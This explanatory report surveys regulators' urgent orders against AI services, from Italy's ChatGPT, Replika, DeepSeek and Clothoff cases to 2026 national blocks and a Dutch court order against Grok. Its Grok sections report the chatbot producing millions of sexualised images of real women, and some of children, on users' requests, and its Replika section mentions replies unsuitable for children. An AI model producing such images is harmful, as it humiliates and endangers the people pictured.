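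Other people switched systems. "Pizzagpt", a ChatGPT substitute, was among the fastest-rising searches linked to the chatbot. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, also stayed available. Accounts differ on whether the large rivals were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Italians could still reach Claude and Google's Bard, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, both launched in Europe after the suspension, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. If those dates are right, Italians had fewer good substitutes than users would have in a similar halt now.

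Bertomeu and colleagues came closest to measuring the change in use directly. They ran financial analysts' reports through tools that detect AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. These tools make mistakes, and analysts are not typical users, since many companies forbid VPNs on their networks. Still, the result suggests that the block reduced use, at least in offices.

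Evasion also affects the estimates of harm to developers. If half of Italian developers had kept using ChatGPT by other routes, a measured fall of 6.4 percent would imply a fall of about 12.8 percent among those who lost access. Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem with their first-week estimate, assuming that few people would have found a way around the block so soon. But the searches peaked on 3 April, inside that week, so the check is weaker than they suggest.

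People may be more likely to get round a block the longer it lasts. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to recognise signs of ChatGPT use in scientific abstracts, such as frequent use of the word "delve". They estimated that researchers had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of new preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7 percent higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service. More than 80 percent of the papers from those countries came from China, where researchers may have had unusually strong reasons to want help with English. The pattern also held among Asian countries where English is not an official language. This is good evidence that a determined profession can get round a national block over many months, but it does not show how many Italians did so in four weeks.

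*Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (Kikuchi, 2024) is best ignored on whether Italians lost access. Kikuchi inferred from a drop in a count of network tests that they had, did not compare Italy with any other country, and dated the block from 27 March to 11 April.

### Privacy and children

None of these studies measured privacy or the protection of children, the aims of the order. Researchers studied code, share prices and hotel reviews because GitHub, stock exchanges and TripAdvisor make such data easy to collect. Nobody publishes a daily count of children using a chatbot or of false statements it makes about real people. The studies also did not check how substitutes such as Pizzagpt treated their users' data. The published results can therefore be used to estimate the harm the halt caused, but not its benefits.

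Measuring the privacy benefits would have been difficult even with OpenAI's help, because the company introduced its new forms across Europe, leaving no European country without them to compare with Italy. The effect on children would have been easier to measure, because OpenAI limited its later age verification system to Italy. A survey of schoolchildren in Italy and France before and after that system started could have shown whether fewer Italian children used ChatGPT.

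## Later urgent privacy orders against AI services

On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it halted ChatGPT, the Garante ordered the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It used the same GDPR power in 2025 against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude pictures. South Korea's regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads, while regulators in Ireland and Brazil tried to stop companies from training AI on people's posts.

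| Case | Legal route | Date | What stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Provisional limitation | 2 February 2023 | The whole service in Italy | Halt suspended on conditions in June 2023; fine in 2025 |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil | Preventive measure | 2 July 2024 | Training on Brazilian users' data | Lifted on conditions on 30 August 2024 |
| Grok's training, Ireland | High Court application | August 2024 | Training on some European posts | Permanent undertaking on 4 September 2024 |
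| DeepSeek, Italy | "Definitive" limitation | 30 January 2025 | The whole service on paper, much less in practice | Still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Regulator's recommendation | 15 February 2025 | New app downloads | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Meta's AI training, Germany | Request for an injunction | Refused on 23 May 2025 | Nothing | Training went ahead |
| Clothoff, Italy | Provisional limitation | 1 October 2025 | The whole service in Italy, on paper | No announced release by July 2026 |

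### Replika

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, creates a virtual companion that users can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Journalists had tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante then did its own check of the app, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). New users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block users even when they said they were underage.

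The Garante's legal objection was to how Luka handled children's data. It reasoned that children in Italy cannot make a contract for a service that takes so much of their personal information, so Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing that data. Luka's privacy notice was too vague to show any other basis.

Luka promptly blocked the app and the website in Italy, but it was slower than OpenAI to negotiate. According to the final decision in the case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka first replied on 3 March and first asked the Garante to lift the halt on 31 March. It asked again in April, attended a hearing in May and offered in June to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. On 22 June, 140 days after the order, the Garante agreed to suspend the halt on six conditions, whereas OpenAI had waited 12 days for its list of conditions.

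Luka had to meet four of its conditions by 28 July: a better privacy notice, an age gate, an easy way for people to exercise their data rights, and a waiting period to stop children rejected by the gate from immediately entering another date of birth. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users flag unsuitable replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them. This last condition concerned the chatbot's behaviour, which had prompted the order.

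On 14 July Luka said it had met all six conditions and would switch on the new measures when the service returned to Italy. The Garante later tested them and found the age check easy to get around. A child who had signed up with a false date of birth could enter the real one afterwards and keep using the app. The 24-hour waiting period did not work in a private browsing window. Software meant to recognise children from their language reacted only when users said unambiguously that they were under 18, and then just asked them to confirm that they were adults.

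In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and gave it 30 days to fix its age check and privacy notice. It also opened a new inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. Luka has challenged the decision in court, according to Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025). The halt led Luka to build an age check where the Garante had found none, but the check was still weak two years later.

In May 2023 Luka had also argued that the Dutch regulator should handle the case as lead authority, saying that it had staff in the Netherlands who helped make decisions about data. It did not name a Dutch company or supply any documents, and its terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante rejected the claim. OpenAI later avoided its Italian fine on a similar argument, but it could rely on the Irish regulator's formal recognition.

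### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's app became a worldwide success in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it for information, citing a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy (Garante Privacy, *IA*, 2025). The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day (TechRadar, *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store*, 2025). On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

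DeepSeek's reply helps explain the speed. The companies said they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, had removed the app from the Italian stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called this answer completely insufficient. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and the Garante found that Italians with existing accounts could still log in through the website.

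Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists several breaches, including DeepSeek's failure to cooperate, its English-only privacy notice, its storage of data in China and its lack of an EU representative. The Garante called the measure a "definitive limitation", although it had not finished investigating and reserved the right to decide otherwise later. It set no release conditions. OpenAI and Luka had received release conditions only after talks, and DeepSeek had left little to discuss by denying that the law applied to it.

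The order seems to have done little to limit Italians' access to DeepSeek. Later in 2025, Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website and already installed apps still worked. New users could not get the app from the stores, but DeepSeek had removed it before the order was issued, possibly in response to the Garante's questions.

In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum described DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. That is hard to reconcile with Longo's account, unless DeepSeek restricted access later. DeepSeek also publishes the trained parameters of its models, so other companies can offer the models to Italians without sending DeepSeek any data.

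South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation from DeepSeek with a non-binding recommendation. It, too, had sent the company questions at the end of January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February, as the commission recommended. Because the commission issued no binding order, this was not strictly a legal halt. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

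The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. By then it had stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy for Korean users. The commission recommended that it also destroy the prompts already transferred. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after leaving them.

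It is unclear why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul but not in Rome. DeepSeek lost less from the Korean suspension because it kept its existing users. The Korean regulator also allowed about two weeks between its questions and the suspension, and a company facing a sudden rush of users may have needed more than a day or two to get advice on foreign privacy law.

### Clothoff and the missing power to block

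Clothoff generates fake nude images from uploaded photos of people, and can also change a person's pose or swap faces. Its operator is AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3, a company based in the British Virgin Islands. The Garante sent the company a request for information on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened investigation into AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3*. The Garante issued its order 56 days later.

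Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, list three main faults. The company did not effectively stop children from using the service or users from uploading photos of children. It lacked proper safeguards for the data of the people pictured. The word "Fake" on the images was barely visible and easy to remove. datenschutz notizen (2025) adds that the company failed to give the Garante adequate documents.

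Of the three services that Italy halted in these cases, Clothoff had the clearest victims, because each image could humiliate a real person who had never agreed to it. But the order, as Liguori and Ciapparelli describe it, limits the processing of Italian users' data, so it might not stop someone in France from uploading a photo of an Italian. OpenAI satisfied the Garante largely by adding a few web pages. Clothoff could not have done the same, because a lawful version would need the consent of the person in the photo, and few people would give it.

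It is also unclear whether the company ever blocked Italian visitors. Garante Privacy's *Press Room*, a list of its main English announcements up to July 2026, has no later entry on Clothoff. According to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the Garante named Clothoff again in a January 2026 warning about AI-made images. Such a warning would suggest that people in Italy could still reach the service.

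The Garante had no power to order internet providers to block a service whose operator would not stop it. Longo explains that Italian law makes providers block illegal betting sites and pirated football streams, but not services that break privacy law. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out DeepSeek's breaches, without explicitly asking for a block. The association, whose members did not include the largest providers, said it was open to dialogue but blocked nothing. The Garante told Longo's newspaper that without the power to block services, it becomes "impossible to enforce our measures".

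Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, can order internet providers to block sites for some purposes. Di Giorgi (2026) describes its first such orders, which required providers to block two pornographic sites under a law on age checks. Beeble's *The Digital Kill Switch* (2026), a post by a company that sells encrypted email, reports that the Garante has asked the government for a similar power over deepfake platforms. Users could also get around provider blocks with a VPN, but the blocks would at least not depend on the operator's cooperation.

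Even a clearer ban needs enforcement. Cavalli (2026) reported on 4 December 2026, in *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo*, that nine out of ten undressing sites were still open despite a new EU ban.

### Orders that stop only training

In the summer of 2024 the social network X was using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission was the lead authority for X, so it could act without waiting for another regulator. In early August it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order under a national law that allows the court to suspend data processing when people's rights need immediate protection. Cross-Border Data Forum says no lead authority had used such powers in an AI case before.

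On 8 August X gave the court an undertaking to stop using the European posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. An undertaking is a formal promise to a court, and a company that breaks one risks punishment for contempt, so it works much like an injunction. X made the undertaking permanent on 4 September, and the case ended. The regulator got what it wanted within days, but the court never had to decide whether the training was lawful, so the regulator had no ruling it could use against other companies.

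Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, had acted a month earlier against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. A new privacy policy, in force from 26 June 2024, allowed Meta to train AI on Brazilian users' public posts. On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to stop this training and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD found that Meta had told users too little, made it too hard for them to object and not protected children's data.

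Meta then switched off its generative AI features in Brazil while it negotiated, although the order concerned only training. On 30 August, after 59 days, the ANPD lifted the ban in return for a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and exclude the data of under-18s from training until the ANPD reached a final decision. The terms resemble those OpenAI accepted in Italy. Meta could still train on the posts of adults who did not object.

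### Why the Cologne court refused

Meta had a similar plan for Europe, which it agreed to pause in June 2024 after talks with the Irish regulator. The regulator did not need to issue an order. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the pause, which lasted nearly a year, with better notices, easier objections and technical safeguards such as removing identifying details from the data. Meta then announced that it would begin training on 27 May 2025. A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

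The court provisionally accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It considered training AI a lawful aim and saw no equally effective method that would intrude less on users, because a model needs large amounts of data. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could often find already, and would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users had been able to object or make their posts private. The court also noted that the Irish regulator had not intervened.

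The organisation also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court found no breach, because Meta did not plan to link a person's Facebook data with the same person's Instagram data. The court acknowledged that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet settled this question.

The case was urgent because training was due to begin four days later. But the claimant also had to show a probable breach, and Meta had spent a year fixing the faults that would have been easiest to prove. The plan the ANPD had reviewed was weaker, with poor notices and an objection form that was difficult to use.

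In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's request for a similar injunction because the foundation had waited too long to ask. Anyone who wants to stop a training run must therefore wait until the company has announced enough detail to challenge, then apply quickly, before the request no longer seems urgent.

Refusing an injunction can be as final in practice as granting one, because if a court later finds at full trial that the training was unlawful, the model will already have learned from the posts. The Cologne judges had to weigh this against the harm to Meta if an injunction turned out to be wrong. A company can start a delayed training run later, even if it loses ground to its rivals. That seems a good argument for a short pause in a close case, but the Cologne court did not think this case was close.

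### Models that have already learned

During training, software repeatedly predicts pieces of text, compares its predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After training, the model can run without the posts it was trained on, and deleting them from the company's servers does not change the parameters.

One person's posts may have shifted billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and those shifts are mixed with the effects of millions of other documents, so nobody can simply subtract that person's share. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from a version saved before the data went in, which can be very expensive. "Unlearning" techniques try to remove the influence of particular data at lower cost, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

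None of the authorities in these cases is known to have ordered a company to delete a model. X's undertaking concerned the use of posts. The Korean regulator asked DeepSeek to destroy text that the company had sent to another firm. The Garante removed some passages from the Replika decision before publishing it. In the published text, the Garante orders Luka only to fix its notice and age check, and leaves the lawfulness of training to the separate inquiry.

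Regulators seem to have the power to make companies delete AI models. In a December 2024 opinion, which the Irish regulator had requested during Meta's pause, the EDPB accepted that a regulator could order a company to erase unlawfully used training data or even the model itself. In the United States, a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures.

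But deletion is poorly suited to an emergency order, because a company cannot easily recreate a deleted model. An authority could instead forbid the company to use the model until the case is decided. That would stop the harm and preserve the model, but it would also shut down every service built on it, which is far more drastic than stopping the next training run.

### What made operators change

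Neither the speed nor the form of an order explains which orders brought changes. The Garante acted against DeepSeek within two days of its first question and obtained almost nothing, while its slow talks with Luka at least produced an age check. A Korean recommendation achieved more than an Italian order backed by criminal penalties.

What an order achieves seems to depend most on whether the operator wants to stay in the country. Luka, Meta and X all wanted to keep serving users in the places where regulators had intervened. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had no plans for Italy, so the threat of losing the Italian market gave it no reason to negotiate. In Korea, it appointed a representative and changed its practices, which suggests that its attitude to the market mattered more than its technology.

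The operator also needs a way to comply and stay in business. Meta could add notices and an objection form and still train on most adults' posts. Luka could keep selling virtual companions after adding an age gate. Clothoff had no comparable way to comply, and its operator was beyond the Garante's practical reach. To stop services like this, a regulator has to be able to cut off access without the operator's help, which the Garante could not do.

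## National blocks and court orders against Grok in 2026

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked access to Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to undress others in photos. The Garante does not have the power to block access in this way. In March, a Dutch court banned only the undressing function and set a daily penalty for noncompliance. All four orders concerned images Grok made, whereas the Irish case of 2024 concerned the posts used to train it. Because the four orders dealt with the same harm from the same product within three months, they allow a fairly direct comparison between halting a whole service and halting one function.

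### The scale of the harm

Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users of X, which xAI then owned, could edit images on the platform with Grok. A user could ask the chatbot's public account to edit someone's photo of a woman to show her in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

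Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find women and one to recognise sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which led to the widely quoted estimate of 23,000. Because that count is small, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

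The 3 million figure is higher partly because it includes men and children, and it counts anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the center did not look at the original photos or establish consent, so some images may show people who had agreed or who do not exist. But both estimates cover only public posts on X, not images made privately in Grok's app or on its website. Even the lower estimate far exceeds the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted at its peak in 2023.

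### Three national blocks

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026) notes that xAI had announced two days earlier that only paying subscribers could create and edit images. The government threatened a permanent ban if xAI did not follow national rules, according to the OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026).

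Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards (TechNode Global, 2026). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says the safeguards at the time relied largely on users reporting images after Grok had made them.

The Philippines announced a ban on Grok on 15 January and imposed it on the 16th. The telecommunications regulator told internet providers to block Grok, and the block was in place within 24 hours, according to BitPinas' *CICC to Lift Ban on Grok AI*.

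None of the blocks lasted long. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after five days. In The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026), the country's cybercrime agency said xAI had promised that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation". NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* (2026) says the change applied only to the Philippine market. Several agencies carried out a technical assessment before Grok returned, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

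Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days. Officials had met X's representatives two days earlier. The regulator's statement in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) relies on X's own confirmation that the safeguards were working. Indonesia also lifted its block, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*.

### Investigations and demands

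European and American authorities left Grok running while they investigated. On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission saw no need for immediate measures because X kept adjusting its filters. Opening the case also removed national regulators' power to enforce the DSA on these matters (Politis, *'X' Rated*), so no member state could use that law to move faster.

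The Commission had not reached a decision more than ten months later. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X has filed three annual risk reports, none of which assesses Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law already required X to assess Grok, because the chatbot is either part of the platform or closely tied to it. If so, gaps in the law do not easily explain the delay.

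In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X around 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October. In July, while the investigation was still open, Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

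California's attorney general had sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand by 16 January, according to a report cited in *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»* (Сизов, 2026). Such a demand is a warning, so the state would have had to sue if xAI had ignored it.

### Tests after the restrictions

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website. On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photos of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the results on X with no sign of moderation. xAI says it introduced stricter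 limits worldwide by 20 January, both on the website and inside X.

Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes tests run on 9 March by Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse. From a photo of a real man, Grok made a video of him undressing without checking whether he had agreed. It also made a sexualised image of an invented girl who, Offlimits said, looked about 14. Three days earlier, the companies' lawyers had written that their clients "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok allowed such images.

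The companies replied that the Grok feature inside X had refused the same prompts when they tried them. Both accounts could be true, since the app may have had weaker filters and a model can respond differently to the same request. The tests were small and run by people looking for gaps, so they show that Grok could still digitally undress people but not how often it did.

### The Dutch order

Offlimits first wrote to the companies on 4 February and got no reply. It applied to the Amsterdam court on 19 February, and the judge ruled on 26 March, two weeks after the hearing. The case rested partly on the GDPR, because Grok has to process a real person's data to undress them, and doing so without their consent breaches the regulation. An image of child abuse may show a child who does not exist, so for those images the judge relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts.

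xAI and X told the court that they shared the foundation's aims and had already taken effective measures. They also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge found this beside the point, because xAI controls the function and is therefore the right party to stop it, whether or not it is also liable for each image.

The companies damaged their own case by insisting that Grok could not produce child abuse images while also arguing that nobody could technically guarantee that it wouldn't. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a minor's age, because the law forbids it. This restriction makes it hard for any company to check its filters, but it left the companies without evidence for their denial.

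The judge prohibited xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI is violating the ban. xAI and two X companies each face a penalty of €100,000 for every day they violate the order, up to €10 million each. A company would reach that limit after 100 days and face no further penalty unless a court set a new one.

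The ban may reach well beyond the Netherlands because it protects people according to where they live, wherever the user is. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* quotes Karlijn Han, a lawyer for Offlimits, as saying the companies must withdraw the function everywhere. Offlimits (2026) argues that this follows because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. This is the winning side's reading, and the judgment contains no explicit worldwide ban. Still, unless xAI checks each pictured person's consent or home country, it probably cannot comply without withdrawing the function everywhere.

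It is unclear whether xAI appealed, changed Grok in response to the ruling or paid any penalty.

### A whole service or one function

This table counts the days from 29 December, when Musk announced the editing feature.

| Authority | Date (2026) | Days | What the measure covered | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 12 | Access to Grok | Probably internet providers | Block lifted |
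| Malaysia | 11 January | 13 | Access to Grok | Probably internet providers | Block lifted on 23 January |
| Ofcom, UK | About 12 January | 14 | Investigation of X | Nobody yet | Still open in October |
| Philippines | 16 January | 18 | Access to Grok | Internet providers | Block lifted on 21 January |
| California | By 16 January | 18 | Demand to stop sexual deepfakes | xAI | Effect unclear |
| European Commission | 26 January | 28 | Investigation of X | Nobody yet | No decision by 3 December |
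| Amsterdam court | 26 March | 87 | Undressing and child abuse images | xAI and X | Compliance unclear |

The blocks were much faster than the Dutch order and did not depend on xAI's cooperation. But they were poorly matched to the harm, because a block in Indonesia only stops people in Indonesia from using Grok. A user in another country can still upload an Indonesian woman's photo and use Grok to undress her in it. The Dutch order would protect a Dutch woman in that situation, at least in principle.

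An internet provider can block Grok's website, but it normally cannot block a single account on X because X's traffic is encrypted. To block the account that posted millions of images, a government needs X's help or has to block all of X.

A ban on one function is harder to check than a block on a whole website, because anyone can see whether a website loads. To find out whether Grok still undresses people in images, somebody has to keep trying new prompts, some of which may be illegal to try. Offlimits had to do this testing itself before the court would act. Because no filter is perfect, a company under a strict ban could owe penalties for rare failures despite serious efforts to prevent them.

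The EU's ban on undressing tools, in force since 2 December 2026, partly avoids this problem. It covers systems made for undressing people in images and those sold without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), which is much larger than the Dutch penalties. However, most of the popular undressing sites were still open when the ban took effect.

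### The free-expression objection

The blocks prevented people who had never misused Grok from using it even for ordinary questions. xAI has maintained that the users who ask for illegal images are to blame. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

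xAI made its free-speech case in the United States, against a state law rather than a national block. Minnesota had prohibited developers and website operators from letting users create realistic images that expose identifiable people's intimate body parts. Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US 'nudify' ban*, reports that xAI claimed First Amendment protection. The company argued that the law was too broad and that much less restrictive measures would achieve the same aims.

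Federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos. Сизов reports that xAI sued almost three months after the law was signed and three days before it took effect, and that the judge took the delay as a sign that the harm was not immediate. The court also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's xAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. An appeals court then blocked the law, Reuters reported in early October in *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

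The availability of less restrictive measures is a much stronger argument against blocking an entire chatbot than against banning one function. The Asian governments replied that the harm was too serious for them to wait. Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's communications minister, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity in VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. Henry Aguda, the Philippine technology minister, said the government could not delay because people were using Grok for child pornography, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*.

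Malaysia's block is the easiest to justify, because the country asked twice for safeguards before blocking Grok. The Philippine block is harder to justify, because X had announced its strictest limits so far two days earlier, although those limits did not cover the app or the website. Both blocks were short, so they disrupted lawful users little.

### Which pressure changed Grok

xAI had a commercial reason to leave the feature alone. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. The company restricted Grok anyway, in four steps.

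| Date (January 2026) | Official pressure | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Malaysia's first notice | |
| 4 | | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children |
| 8 | Malaysia's second notice | Image creation on X limited to paying users |
| 10–12 | Indonesian and Malaysian blocks; Ofcom's investigation | |
| 14 | | No more edits of real people into revealing clothing by Grok's account |
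| 16 | Philippine block; California's demand | |
| 20 | | Stricter limits worldwide, including on the website |

The blocks came too late to have caused the changes of 4 and 8 January, although fear of a block might have caused them. Conger and colleagues report that the 8 January paywall had already reduced the number of images significantly. The later changes came soon after several governments had acted, so the dates alone are not enough to tell which government's actions mattered. The EU investigation and the Dutch order came after all four changes.

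xAI says it applied the limits of 20 January worldwide. If it had only wanted to return to Malaysia and the Philippines, it could have changed Grok there and nowhere else, as OpenAI did with age verification in Italy. This suggests that xAI was responding to the general outcry or to the threat of action in larger markets, but a single worldwide filter may also have been easier to run. The blocks probably helped to speed up the later changes. The clearest sign of a separate effect is xAI's promise to remove image manipulation in the Philippines.

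Researchers could have tested that promise by sending Grok the same harmless photo-editing requests every day from Manila and from a city with no block. If Grok refused them only in Manila, the Philippine block would be the likely cause. Comparing Dutch and Belgian accounts in the same way before and after 26 March could have shown whether the court order changed Grok's responses.

xAI's internal messages and software records would be better evidence still, because they would show who ordered each change and why. The Commission has told X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

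## The Dutch ruling against the SyRI welfare fraud system

The Dutch government ran SyRI itself, under a law parliament passed for that purpose. SyRI's opponents had to persuade a court that the law breached human rights, which took 680 days. The governments dealing with Grok, by contrast, had a foreign company they could put pressure on.

### From linked records to a risk report

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) grew out of older experiments, which The Hague District Court described in its judgment. In 2005, the Waterproof project used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The privacy regulator criticised the project, and a government investigation service then built a closed environment for linking records, known as the black box. Between 2008 and 2014, anti-fraud teams from several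 agencies ran 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its precursor. SyRI got its own legal basis on 1 January 2014.

A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies asked the minister of social affairs to run one. These bodies could be municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate or the two agencies that pay most national benefits, UWV and SVB. The request had to specify the data, the risk indicators and the risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would fall outside these categories.

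The Inlichtingenbureau, an agency that handles data exchange for municipalities, merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. This step, called pseudonymisation, hid people's identities during the comparison, but the agency kept a key that could reverse it.

Software then checked the coded records against the risk model. A record earned points for each indicator it matched, with rarer indicators generally worth more. A person whose total exceeded a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. The government never disclosed the indicators, points or cut-off. It gave only examples of suspicious patterns, such as someone who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles within a short time.

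The agency decoded the potential hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who looked for false alarms. For the remaining cases, the minister sent risk reports to the participating bodies, and to the police or prosecutors if they asked. A risk report was not proof of fraud, and no agency could punish someone based on one alone. The ministry could keep a report in a register for two years without telling the person concerned, who could find out only by asking.

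### Five projects and few results

The government started five SyRI projects under the 2014 law. One was in Eindhoven, one in Capelle aan den IJssel, one in the Schalkwijk district of Haarlem and two in Rotterdam, where one covered the Afrikaander neighbourhood and the other covered Bloemhof and Hillesluis. The State confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

The Capelle project is the best documented. In Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2018), a record of an MP's questions and the government's answers, State Secretary Tamara van Ark reported that SyRI had produced 137 risk reports on individuals, which gave the local team 41 addresses to look at. In the 2019 record of the same title, Van Ark acknowledged that the reports had played no part in the team's investigations. Some data fields had been filled in wrongly, so the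 files were not linked properly.

The team in Capelle investigated 113 other files and found no violation in 62 of them. The press had reported these as SyRI's results, but the agencies had picked the files through ordinary information sharing. This method led the team to violations in a town where SyRI contributed nothing.

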